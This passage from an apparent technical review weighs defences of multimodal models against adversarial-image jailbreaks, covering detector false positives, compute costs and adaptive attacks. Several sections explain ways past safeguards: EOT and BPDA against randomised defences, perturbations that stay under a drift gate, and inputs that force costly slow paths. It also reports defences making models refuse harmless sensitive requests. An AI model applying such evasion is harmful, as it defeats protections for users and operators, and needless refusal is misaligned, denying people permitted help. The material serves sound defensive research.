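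Retraining the model to resist attacks also lowers accuracy on harmless inputs. In the same comparison, two versions of LLaVA trained this way, R-LLaVA-G and AdPO, scored 25.26% and 35.50% on clean TextVQA, both more than 10 points below SmoothShift.

### How much noise can SmoothGuard add?

Su and colleagues chose SmoothGuard's noise level by testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B on part of POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are in a picture. Accuracy peaked at a noise level between 0.1 and 0.2, fluctuated more above that range, and gradually declined after 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.1 typically changes a value by about 26 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, which is clearly visible.

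On a subset of jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 58.8% without noise to 30.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and about 26% at 0.3, with no consistent improvement beyond that. A level of 0.1 therefore provides most of the protection. Tripling the noise lowers the success rate by only about five more percentage points and reaches the level where accuracy starts to fall.

The full POPE tests used a noise level of 0.1. With the noise, Qwen did slightly better and LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse. Both models also kept nearly the same scores on LLaVA-Bench, where a language model graded their longer answers. These results are encouraging for ordinary scenes, but POPE is a weak test of fine detail because whole objects stay recognisable in a noisy picture. The TextVQA results above are a reason to test SmoothGuard on small print before relying on it for documents.

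### Does rewording the question cost anything?

PDA can't remove detail from the picture, and scores on unattacked pictures change little when it is used. With PDA, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 86.2% to 87.1%, and its CLIPScore for COCO captions rose from 0.858 to 0.860. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 0.7 percentage points on VQAv2 and 0.003 on CLIPScore. In the same tests, adversarially trained encoders lowered the 7B model's VQAv2 accuracy to 82.8% (FARE) and 78.7% (TeCoA).

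On ImageNet-D, PDA raised accuracy on clean pictures from 62.5% to 75.8% for the smaller model and from 64.6% to 79.8% for the larger one, so part of its improvement under attack probably comes from better questioning in general. Xu and colleagues didn't test questions about writing, where three simple questions may be no easier to answer than one.

Clean scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 86.2% on VQAv2 here but 76.40% in Chen and colleagues' tests, so only the score changes within each paper are informative.

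### How often do detectors flag harmless inputs?

For image inputs, Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard caught 88.25% of 400 attacks, and that 74% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. It therefore flagged 477 inputs, 353 of them attacks and 124 harmless. The test included 600 harmless inputs, so the false-positive rate was 20.7%.

Some of these errors occur because JailGuard assumes that a harmless request gets a stable answer. One text prompt in the study asked for names for a friendly group on Telegram. The model suggested different names each time, and JailGuard treated the variety as a sign of attack. A request for a story or a joke about a photograph could cause the same problem. JailGuard would have classified most of the misclassified inputs correctly with a single kind of alteration, but mixing several kinds made the answers diverge too much or too little. If the system could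 always choose the right alteration, its accuracy on images would rise from 82.9% to 98.2%, but an operator can't know which one that is.

FlowGuard avoids comparing written answers. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, designed it to detect jailbreaks from the way a model combines the picture and the text. For each input, it

1. runs the model on the question alone, on the picture with the neutral request "Describe this image", and on both together;
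2. records each time how probable every possible first token of the answer is;
3. measures how far the combined result departs from each of the other two, how well those two agree, and whether combining them makes the model more certain;
4. flags the input if these four numbers are unusual compared with those from 10,000 harmless VQAv2 examples.

If FlowGuard flags an input, the model doesn't answer. To compare how FlowGuard and other defences affect harmless inputs, Yeon and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B's percentage accuracy on three test sets. One, VizWiz, contains photographs taken by blind people, which are often blurred or badly framed. Another, MOSSBench, contains harmless requests that sound sensitive and often trigger refusals.

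| | VQAv2 | VizWiz | MOSSBench | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.4 | 56.2 | 82.1 | – |
| CIDER | 74.5 | 35.2 | 76.8 | 10.4 |
| MirrorCheck | 75.1 | 38.1 | 77.5 | 9.0 |
| UniGuard | 78.2 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 6.2 |
| ECSO | 76.5 | 51.2 | 78.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 74.8 | 3.0 |
| FlowGuard | 77.1 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 2.4 |

CIDER (unrelated to the caption score CIDEr) compares a picture with versions cleaned by a diffusion model. Like MirrorCheck, it lowers scores on VizWiz by about 20 points. Yeon and colleagues attribute this to errors in the generated pictures when the original is poor quality. This is a serious weakness because VizWiz questions come from blind people, who depend on the answers more than most people do.

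FlowGuard has the smallest average loss, at 2.4 points. Yeon and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.4%, which may be slightly too low. Blocking a harmless input lowers accuracy only if the model would have answered correctly, which it did about 73% of the time on these test sets. A loss of 2.4 points would therefore normally require a false-positive rate above 3%.

The threshold results suggest the same thing. With FlowGuard's fixed settings, attack success averaged 14.8% with 0.1% false positives, 9.5% with 5.2%, and 7.8% with 9.8%. The automatic setting did better than the middle one on both measures, with 8.2% attack success and 2.4% false positives. If these settings only move the threshold on the same score, as they do in standard software for this kind of detector, a setting that flags fewer inputs can't also catch more attacks. The difference may come from variation between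 runs. FlowGuard still compares well with the alternatives, but an operator should measure its false positives on their own images.

### What happens when attacks are rare?

In a typical test set, 40% or half of the inputs are attacks. Suppose instead that a service receives 100,000 pictures, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attack. Suppose also that its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures.

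| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless pictures | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms point to real attacks. If the service refuses every request that raises an alarm, it turns away 4,995 harmless requests to stop 95 attacks. Few users would put up with this, and the operator would probably switch the detector off. JailGuard's rates on its own test set would produce about 88 true alarms and 20,600 false ones.

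The same detector is much less harmful if an alarm only triggers a second look. Suppose that all the questions are about writing, and that the service runs LLaVA with SmoothShift as the slower procedure. LLaVA answers 48.61% of clean TextVQA questions correctly, and SmoothShift costs it 2.83 percentage points. If the wrongly flagged pictures are no harder or easier than the rest, the service loses the following number of correct answers on harmless pictures:

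| Policy | Calculation | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every flagged picture | 4,995 × 48.61% | 2,428 |
| Apply SmoothShift to every picture | 99,900 × 2.83% | 2,827 |
| Apply SmoothShift only to flagged pictures | 4,995 × 2.83% | 141 |

Refusing 5% of the pictures does almost as much damage as altering all of them. Altering only the flagged pictures reduces the loss to about a twentieth, but the five undetected attacks then reach the model unaltered.

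Having a person review the 5,090 alarms is less practical, since it would take about 85 hours at one minute each. A second automatic check could reduce the number to review. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, about 90 attacks and 250 harmless pictures would remain. In practice, an unusual but harmless picture may well fail both checks. The same arithmetic applies to the two-architecture check, where the two models can disagree about far more than 5% of harmless questions.

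### How often do defended models refuse without reason?

A defence that adds a safety warning to the prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests, even without a detector. In Yeon and colleagues' tests, UniGuard only appended "DO NOT include harmful content in your response" to each question. This barely affected scores on VQAv2 and VizWiz but lowered the MOSSBench score by 16.7 points. Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier that blocks requests it classifies as unsafe, lowered the MOSSBench score by 7.3 points and the other two by about 1 point or less. The researchers attribute both MOSSBench drops to false refusals. These refusals occur mainly when a request mentions a sensitive subject for a good reason, so a test on everyday photographs can miss them.

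Researchers often count refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found that this had badly misled them in their earlier work. They had tested eight InternVL and Qwen-VL models with several combinations of three defences: a fixed safety instruction added to the prompt, an instruction to reason step by step about whether the request was harmful before answering, and a majority vote over five copies of the picture with Gaussian noise.

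The researchers re-examined 28,000 answers to harmless questions, of which their keyword rule had flagged 7,532, or 27%, as refusals. They used a language model to judge nearly all of the flagged answers and a tenth of most of the others. Scaling up from these judgements, they estimated about 138 refusals, or 0.52% of the usable answers. The keyword count was 54.6 times as high.

The instruction to reason step by step caused most of the error. It had the model consider whether the request involved "harmful, illegal, or unethical content", and the keyword rule treated the words "harmful" and "unethical" alone as signs of refusal. The rule therefore counted a model as refusing when it used those words to call a question harmless and then answered it. Of the 7,376 flagged answers that the judge considered real answers, 90.1% came from configurations with this instruction, and nearly all of those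 repeated its wording. The rule also misread phrases such as "I cannot determine", which sometimes meant only that the picture was unclear. It missed real refusals too, including 27 of 31 that came directly from the system.

The same rule can overstate how well a defence works under attack. When a harmful request accompanies the picture, the rule counts any answer containing a refusal word as safe, even if the model then complies. Adding both kinds of safety instruction raised the keyword safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and attack collection, but Nutfullin and colleagues can't tell how much of that increase reflects safer behaviour.

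The researchers' correction supports the conclusion that these models didn't refuse ordinary questions on a large scale, but it doesn't establish which defence causes the fewest refusals. The highest estimate for any combination was 3.24%, but it could be as low as 0.4%, depending on how the researchers resolved conflicting verdicts. In 580 cases where the judge assessed the same answer twice, its verdicts matched 95.3% of the time overall, but agreement on which answers were refusals was only 18.2%. The judge also assessed the answers without the questions.

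The audit also can't show whether the defended answers were right, because the stored prompts omitted the multiple-choice options and the researchers couldn't score accuracy. The refusal rate leaves out empty and unusable answers, which help a user no more than a refusal does. The published figures imply more than a thousand of these. The noise defence was a simplified stand-in for SmoothVLM that used Gaussian noise instead of masking, so its results are weak evidence about the published method. The questions came from MMBench, a general test of picture understanding. The large losses on MOSSBench suggest that refusal rates could be much higher for people who ask about medicines, weapons in a museum or other sensitive subjects.

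## How much computation and delay do the defences add?

Defences also make users wait longer and require operators to use more hardware. Computation is the total work the processors do for a request, delay is how long the user waits, and memory is the space the models and their working data take up on the graphics cards. These three can change separately. Suppose one multimodal model answers in 1.8 seconds and a second, differently built model answers in 2.5. If they run at the same time on separate cards and comparing the answers takes 0.1 seconds, the user waits 2.6 seconds, which is the slower model's time plus the comparison. Together, the cards do 4.3 seconds of work before the comparison, and both models have to stay in memory. If the models ran one after the other on one card, the user would wait 4.4 seconds.

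Even when the two models run in parallel, the average wait can be longer than either model's average, because response times vary and the check has to wait for whichever model is slower on each question. If each model independently takes 1 second for half of the questions and 3 seconds for the rest, each averages 2 seconds, but the wait for both averages 2.5 seconds. Many services also show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but a check that compares finished answers has to hold back all the text until both models are done.

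At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so two need 28 GB. If both systems use the same language model and differ only in the encoder, a second encoder the size of LLaVA-1.5's adds less than 1 GB, but the language model still has to run twice.

### Why ten copies needn't take ten times as long

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the graphics card has to fetch all the model's weights from its memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the card processes several copies of a picture as a batch, it fetches the weights once for all of them. Each copy still needs its own arithmetic, so the delay starts to grow once the processors are fully occupied.

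Seferis and colleagues measured the delay for certification, which needs many noisy copies of each picture. With LLaVA-1.6 on four A100 cards, the answers took about 1.6 seconds for up to roughly 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and about 38 seconds for 1,000. Across the four cards, that is about 11 card-seconds for 100 copies and 150 for 1,000. They expect doubling the number of cards to halve the delay, but this wouldn't reduce the total computation. They also point out that a handful of copies can show that certification will fail, so an operator can stop early.

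Batching may help less in a real service, where the operator already fills each batch with requests from different users. Each extra copy of an input then takes a place that another request could have used. Fifty copies that add no delay in a laboratory could displace 49 other requests on a busy server.

Batches also need memory. The language model stores intermediate vectors for every token to avoid recomputing them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these take about half a megabyte per token, or 0.3 GB for the 576 tokens of one picture. Ten copies need 3 GB, and a hundred need 30 GB, twice as much as the model's weights.

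### What does each kind of defence add?

The times in this table are comparable only between rows from the same tests, because the models and hardware differ between tests. The FlowGuard times also exclude the time the protected model takes to answer, which the other times include. A dash means the table has no measured time for that defence.

| Defence | Extra calls to the multimodal model | Extra networks | Time per picture | Tests and hardware |
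|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | None | 1.8 s | VALD tests, RTX 6000 Ada |
| One filter or shift | 0 | None | – | – |
| Diffusion purification, CoDefend | 0 | Image editor, 7-billion-weight language model | – | – |
| Diffusion check, CIDER | 0 | Diffusion model, encoder | 8.5 s | FlowGuard tests, same hardware for all methods |
| Voting, SmoothVLM with ten copies | 10 | 27-billion-weight language model | 52.7 s | VALD tests, RTX 6000 Ada |
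| Voting, full PDA | 14 | Language model | 15.5 s (4.5 s undefended) | PDA tests, RTX A6000 |
| Certification, 100 copies | About 100 | 9-billion-weight language model | 2.8 s | Certification tests, four A100s |
| JailGuard, eight variants | 8 | Small text encoder | – | – |
| VALD, picture cleared at once | 0 | None | 1.9 s | VALD tests, RTX 6000 Ada |
| VALD, all stages | 10 | Small text encoder, 27-billion-weight language model | 22.9 s | VALD tests, RTX 6000 Ada |
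| MirrorCheck | 0 | Image generator, 1–10 encoders | About 15 s | MirrorCheck tests, RTX A6000 |
| MirrorCheck | 0 | Image generator, one encoder | 4.5 s | FlowGuard tests, same hardware for all methods |
| FlowGuard | 3, for the first token only | Small anomaly detector | 1.3 s | FlowGuard tests, same hardware for all methods |
| Full second model | 0, but one call to the second model | Second multimodal model | Slower model plus comparison | Calculated |

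A single filter adds almost no computation. Smoothing a 336 by 336 pixel image with a bilateral filter takes roughly 0.1 billion arithmetic operations, while LLaVA-1.5-7B uses about 8 trillion just to process the image's tokens.

Diffusion purification runs a diffusion model many times but leaves the number of calls to the protected model unchanged, so counting those calls misses the added computation. Zhu and colleagues describe purification as light compared with adversarial training, which is fair because it avoids retraining the protected model. But their defence also runs a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, about as large as the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

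#### Six times faster than what?

Yeon and colleagues say that FlowGuard reduces latency by up to six times compared with diffusion-based checks, not with an undefended model. FlowGuard took 1.3 seconds, against 8.5 for CIDER and 4.5 for MirrorCheck. Llama Guard 4 took 2.3 seconds, and UniGuard was slightly faster than FlowGuard at 1.1 seconds.

UniGuard's time is oddly long, because appending a sentence to the question should take almost no time if the measurement excludes generating the model's answer. The times may include some fixed overhead, in which case FlowGuard's own check takes less than 1.3 seconds.

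Checking three tokens of the answer took 3.9 seconds and checking ten took 12.8, while the AUC rose only from 0.942 with one token to 0.944 with three and 0.948 with ten. Because the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, the program probably processed the whole input again for each one. Storing the intermediate vectors should make later tokens much faster to check. That could be worthwhile, since Yeon and colleagues report that the three-token check caught 2.1% of the attacks that had evaded the one-token check.

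#### Two very different times for MirrorCheck

Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per picture: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for generating a new picture from it and 10 for comparing the two pictures. In the FlowGuard tests, MirrorCheck took 4.5 seconds, which is close to the time for the generation step alone. Those tests used one encoder for the comparison, while MirrorCheck can use up to ten, which may explain much of the difference.

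Fares and colleagues also say that reducing the generator's steps from 50 to 10 cuts the total to 1.2 seconds, with a slight loss in detection. This doesn't fit their breakdown, because generation (1 second, a fifth of the original time) and captioning (0.2 seconds) already take 1.2 seconds, leaving no time for the comparison. If the comparison still takes 10 seconds, the total is about 11.

#### Where does SmoothVLM's time go?

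In the tests by Kadvil and colleagues, SmoothVLM used the same number of copies and the same 27-billion-weight language model as VALD, but took more than twice as long as all of VALD's stages combined. Captioning the original and ten copies should take about 20 seconds with either method. SmoothVLM then has the language model compare the original caption with each of the other ten, which takes the remaining 33 seconds, or about 3.3 seconds per comparison. VALD gives the language model all the captions in a single call, which takes 2.8 seconds. Batching SmoothVLM's comparisons would probably save a lot of time.

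### What does checking first save?

SmoothVLM and JailGuard run the model on every copy of every picture. VALD first tests whether the encoder's vectors stay stable, and questions the model about the copies only if they don't. If the first check flags a share r of all pictures, and each flagged picture needs K more calls, then

$$\text{average calls} = 1 + K r$$

VALD uses ten copies and flags about 5% of clean pictures. When nobody is attacking, it therefore makes an average of 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 model calls per picture, compared with 11 if it questioned the model about every copy. If 10% of the pictures are attacks and VALD flags all of them, the share of pictures flagged is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the average rises to 1 + 10 × 0.145 = 2.45 calls.

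Calls aren't the whole cost. On an RTX 6000 Ada card, LLaVA-1.5-7B takes 1.8 seconds to caption a picture, and the first check adds 0.1. The encoder processes the picture and its ten copies in one batch, which explains why this step is so quick. A flagged picture needs another 18.0 seconds for the copies, 0.2 for comparing the answers and 2.8 for merging them, so

$$\text{average time} = 1.9 + 21.0\,r \text{ seconds}$$

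Kadvil and colleagues measured the average for two of the four mixtures below, and the formula fits both well.

| Share of attacks | Share flagged | Average calls | Calculated time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.5 | 3.0 s | – |
| 5% | 9.75% | 1.98 | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| 10% | 14.5% | 2.45 | 4.9 s | – |
| 50% | 52.5% | 6.25 | 12.9 s | 12.8–12.9 s |

The formula slightly overestimates the time when answers from the copies agree, because VALD then skips the merging step.

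The saving is large as long as attacks are rare. When half the pictures are attacks, VALD takes seven times as long on average as the undefended model, so the figures from Kadvil and colleagues don't support their claim that the added computation and delay stay minimal even with many attacked pictures. When 95% of the pictures are clean, VALD is about 14 times faster than SmoothVLM on average. They describe it as 27 times faster, but that is true only of pictures that pass the first check.

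Few users wait close to the average time, because most get an answer in 1.9 seconds while about one harmless picture in twenty takes 20 seconds or more. Captioning the copies took 18.0 seconds, exactly ten times the 1.8 seconds for one caption, so the model evidently processed them one after another. If a batch of ten took about as long as a single caption, as in the certification tests, the slow path would take roughly 7 seconds instead of 23, with about the same amount of computation.

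Checking pictures first doesn't save memory unless the operator loads VALD's merging model only when it is needed, which would add more delay. At two bytes per weight, the merging model occupies 54 GB, nearly four times as much as LLaVA-1.5-7B. But one merging model can serve many copies of the multimodal model, because most pictures never reach it.

Setting the threshold on unrepresentative pictures also adds computation and delay. If VALD flagged 20% of clean pictures, the average would rise to three calls and 6.1 seconds even with no attacks.

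### Cheaper versions of PDA

The full version of PDA asks the multimodal model 15 questions about each picture. Xu and colleagues also tested three versions that need less computation, which use five reworded questions and don't split them into simpler ones. In PDA-RJV, the multimodal model gives an answer and a short reason for each question, a language model judges each answer separately, and a vote decides. PDA-RDA sends all five answers and reasons in one call to the language model, which decides. PDA-PV, the simple vote with freer rewording, asks for no reasons and needs the language model only to write the questions.

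The table compares how long they take with how much accuracy they recover under attack. The times are for LLaVA-1.5-13B on ImageNet-D, while the gains are for the 7B model. Xu and colleagues tested the full version separately, and the undefended scores in that test were slightly lower, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Version | Questions about the picture | Language-model calls | Time | Gain on VQAv2 | Gain on ImageNet-D |
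|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 0 | 4.5 s | – | – |
| Full PDA | 15 | 22 | 15.5 s | 30.9 points | 32.2 points |
| PDA-RJV | 5 | 6 | 10.5 s | 18.0 points | 22.2 points |
| PDA-RDA | 5 | 2 | 6.0 s | 14.0 points | 19.0 points |
| PDA-PV | 5 | 1 | 5.5 s | 11.2 points | 30.2 points |

PDA-PV adds only one second on ImageNet-D and keeps nearly all of the full version's gain there, but it keeps little more than a third of the gain on VQAv2. Choosing between two object names seems to need less evidence than answering varied questions.

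PDA-PV processed five questions in only a second more than the undefended model took for one, so the calls probably ran in parallel. Calls to the language model affect the delay more. PDA-RJV and PDA-RDA use the same number of questions about the picture and both prompt for reasons, but PDA-RJV needs four more language-model calls and takes 4.5 seconds longer.

The best version also depends on the multimodal model. On ImageNet-D, PDA-PV raised DeepSeek-VL's accuracy from 46.4% to 70.2%, while PDA-RJV raised it to 53.4%. InternVL3 gained more from PDA-RJV, which raised its accuracy from 25.8% to 39.4%, compared with 31.4% for PDA-PV. For Ovis2 on VQAv2, none of the three versions changed the score by more than two points.

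Using three reworded questions instead of five also saves computation. With PDA-RJV on ImageNet-D, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 49.2% with three questions, 53.2% with five and 52.2% with nine. The gap between three and five may be chance, because the same version with five questions scored 49.0% in a separate table.

Using a smaller language model to reduce computation is riskier, because the defended model can then score lower than it would with no defence. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Ovis2's score on attacked VQAv2 pictures fell from 88.0% without a defence to 61.2%, and InternVL3's fell from 69.6% to 58.4%. With a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights, the scores were 89.2% and 70.2%.

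### Can an attacker run up the bill?

If a defence runs extra computation on suspicious pictures, an attacker can waste the operator's computing time by sending pictures that always fail the first check. With VALD, each of these takes 22.9 seconds instead of 1.9, about twelve times as long. The extra computation is a minor drawback when false flags happen by chance, but it could be serious if someone causes them on purpose.

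Suppose a service handles one picture at a time on a single card. VALD takes about 2.95 seconds on average for a harmless picture, so the card can process 1,220 harmless pictures an hour. If an attacker sends 100 pictures an hour that all go through every stage, they take up 2,290 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, leaving time for only about 440 harmless ones. Without a defence, the same 100 pictures would take up three minutes.

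Forcing a picture onto the slower path is probably easier than making the model give a particular wrong answer, because the attacker doesn't have to control the answer or hide the change to the picture. An attacker with access to the encoder can compute a perturbation that makes the encoder's vectors as unstable as possible under blur and compression. If they don't have access, they can try unusual pictures and see which take longest to answer, since the delay reveals which path a picture took. They could also add a perturbation that makes the model write needlessly long answers, and the operator would then pay for up to eleven of them.

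Other defences have the same weakness if they add work when in doubt. Yeon and colleagues suggest checking more tokens only when FlowGuard's score is close to its threshold, so an attacker could craft inputs that score in that range. An attacker could also trigger the slow fallback of a two-architecture check with ambiguous pictures that make the two models disagree. If the fallback is a human reviewer, each picture costs far more than a few seconds of computing. A defence that does the same work for every picture avoids this weakness, but it adds the full computation and delay every time.

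An operator can limit the damage by billing or capping users according to the computing time they use instead of the number of pictures they send. Flagged pictures can also go into a separate queue so they don't delay other users. When that queue is full, the service can fall back on a single filter or shift, which gives some protection and needs only one model call. This is safer than skipping the defence, because an attacker could fill the queue with flagged pictures and then send the real attack. It also avoids refusing all flagged pictures, which would deny access to harmless users with unusual pictures.

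## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most results so far come from tests in which the attacker knows the model but not the defence. Such tests can mislead, and drift gating is an example. In their main tests, Malik and colleagues computed every perturbation on CLIP alone and only then switched the defence on. They consider this realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what an operator has added to it. They also argue that this kind of test suits their method because the gate only detects attacks and leaves the picture unchanged.

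The second argument is weak, because the gate decides whether the defence runs. If strong noise moves a picture's vector by less than the threshold, CLIP processes the picture without protection, and nearly every attack succeeds. The attackers in the test had no reason to keep this drift low. An attacker who knew about the gate would look for a perturbation that fools CLIP while keeping the drift below the threshold. Such perturbations may be rare, but the test can't establish that because nobody in it looked for them.

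Malik and colleagues also tried EOT-PGD, an attack designed for use against randomised defences. If they computed it on CLIP alone, as in their main protocol, the computation didn't include the defence's randomness, so it didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

### How do researchers attack through a defence?

PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless. Perturbations that fool the model still exist, but the attack can't find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes: a step in the defence may have no usable gradient, random changes may make the gradient differ on every run, or a long chain of computations may shrink it to almost nothing or make it extremely large.

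For randomness, the standard tool is expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of attacking one altered copy, the attacker looks for a perturbation that does the most damage on average over the alterations t that the defence might choose:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\big] \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(t_k(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

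Here f is the model and L measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker cannot average over every possible alteration, so they sample K of them at each step. A larger K gives a steadier gradient but takes proportionally more computation.

For steps without a usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values to multiples of 32, researchers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real rounding step to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if rounding were a smooth function. The simplest such function leaves the picture unchanged, which works well enough if the rounded picture looks much like the original.

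If the attacker computes gradients using a poor stand-in for the defence, the attack is weakened and the defence looks stronger than it is. For example, if a defence shifts the picture by three pixels and the attacker ignores the shift, every gradient value is three pixels out of place.

### What happened to the defences for image classifiers?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Among other combinations, they tested feature squeezing that used both fewer colour levels and smoothing, and a set of separately developed detectors. An attacker who accounted for the whole combination still succeeded with small perturbations. Adding another check therefore guarantees little if the attacker can account for it when computing the attack.

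A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers had claimed they held up against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They included two that still serve as models for newer defences: the input transformations of Guo and colleagues, which include total-variation minimisation, and the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reviews this work and concludes that randomised defences are effective against an attacker with limited knowledge but fail against one with full access.

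Defence papers then began to include their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them against such attacks. An attack can use EOT and BPDA correctly and still miss the weak point of a particular defence.

BaRT applies a random series of transformations to each input. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found that BaRT's original evaluation used an ineffective BPDA attack and so probably overestimated its robustness. They then built the strongest random-transformation defence they could and attacked it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The usual EOT attack cut accuracy by 19%, while their improved attack cut it by 83%.

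One warning sign of a misleading result is that larger budgets barely help the attacker. Another is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, even though a white-box attacker has more information. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), who studied defences that inject random noise into the network, warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five usual signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients. Failing the checklist is still good evidence of a problem.

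### Can random alterations protect a model that is trained to ignore them?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that random alteration has a built-in weakness. Put step by step, the argument is this:

1. The attacker doesn't know which alteration the defence will draw. This protects the model only if it responds differently to different draws, so that a perturbation computed for one draw fails on another.
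2. A model that responds differently to different draws also makes more mistakes on harmless pictures.
3. To recover that accuracy, the defender trains the model on altered pictures, which teaches it to give the same answer whatever the draw.
4. Once the model has learned this, a perturbation computed for one draw also works on the others, and the randomness no longer protects it.

Suppose a defence picks one of ten alterations at random. If a perturbation works only on the alteration it was computed for, an attacker who guesses succeeds 10% of the time. If training makes the model treat five of the ten alike, the same attacker succeeds up to half the time. If the model treats all ten alike, the attacker succeeds every time. Gao and colleagues also found that many of these defences had too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD.

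The operator of a frozen multimodal model never takes the third step, but the model's original training may already have made it insensitive to many alterations. In the SmoothShift tests, random shifts, rotations and rescalings without smoothing lowered LLaVA's clean COCO score by less than half a point. If that insensitivity extended to attacked pictures, SmoothShift's randomness would add almost no protection.

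Chen and colleagues computed perturbations for one fixed shift and tested them on others. On both COCO and TextVQA, the attacks were strongest when the two shifts matched and generally weaker when they didn't. Choosing the shift at random therefore gives a frozen model some protection against an attacker who prepares for a single draw. But the results also mean that a model can be steady on clean pictures and not on attacked ones, and the fourth step of the argument needs it to be steady on attacked ones.

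An attacker who uses EOT searches for perturbations that survive every random draw. Such perturbations plausibly exist, since the model recognises a real dog after nearly any shift, and an attacker can try to imitate the features it relies on. Random shifts also add less variety than the number of possible shifts suggests. LLaVA-1.5's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a picture can line up with the patch grid in only 14 × 14 = 196 ways. Rotation, rescaling and smoothing add more variety.

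In tests by Kadvil and colleagues, cropped copies gave no protection against M-Attack, which already crops the picture while computing the perturbation and doesn't need the model's weights.

The argument doesn't apply to certified smoothing. Its guarantee holds against any attack within the radius and gets stronger when the model gives the same answer on every noisy copy of the input.

### Which multimodal defences have faced such attacks?

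The tests differ too much for a ranking. The table lists what each attack took into account.

| Defence | What the attack took into account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothShift | Every step, averaged over random settings | Accuracy generally falls as K grows but stays above the undefended model's |
| PDA | Reworded questions, simpler sub-questions, or both | 53–55% on ImageNet-D and 70–74% on VQAv2, compared with 57% and 75% under ordinary PGD |
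| MirrorCheck | The model, the image generator and ten encoders | More than 98% detected with seven or more encoders |
| Feature-space smoothing | The encoder and the added networks | 65 of 100 pictures described correctly, compared with 1 without the defence |
| F3 | The defence, in a 20-step attack | A score of 60.23, compared with 33.02 for JPEG compression |
| Response profiles | The detector | An AUC of 77–86% |
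| VALD | Only cropping, in one of three attacks | Crops alone give no protection, but the mixture of alterations does |
| Drift gating | Nothing, in the main tests | – |

#### SmoothShift

Chen and colleagues attacked SmoothShift on TextVQA using exact gradients for every step except the smoothing filter, which needed a stand-in because it either includes or excludes each neighbouring pixel. Each time the attack evaluated a perturbation, it drew K new settings of the defence and averaged over them. The defence then used its own setting, which the attacker didn't know.

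The attack partly circumvented the defence. Chen and colleagues stress that accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model at both perturbation budgets, but the undefended model is easy to beat. At 4/255 it scored only 10.92%, compared with 42.42% for SmoothShift against attackers who didn't know about it. Accuracy generally kept falling as K grew, so an attacker with more time might push it lower.

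The comparison of SmoothShift with other defences uses a cruder attack, which treats each whole defence as if it left the picture unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for a filter, but for a shift it assigns the gradient to the wrong pixels. The comparison therefore favours SmoothShift over defences that don't move the picture.

#### PDA

PDA varies the question but doesn't change the image, so Xu and colleagues averaged their attacks over the random paraphrases, the random sub-questions, or both. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy.

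| Attack at 2/255 | ImageNet-D, undefended | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQAv2, undefended | VQAv2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| Averaged over paraphrases | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| Averaged over sub-questions | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| Averaged over both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that PDA's gains aren't just the result of a mismatch between attack and defence. The gap between the defended and undefended scores hardly changes under the adaptive attacks, at 32 or 33 points on ImageNet-D and 30 to 32 on VQAv2. But that means these attacks did about as much extra damage to the undefended model as to PDA. They were slightly stronger in general, and there is little sign that they exploited the defence.

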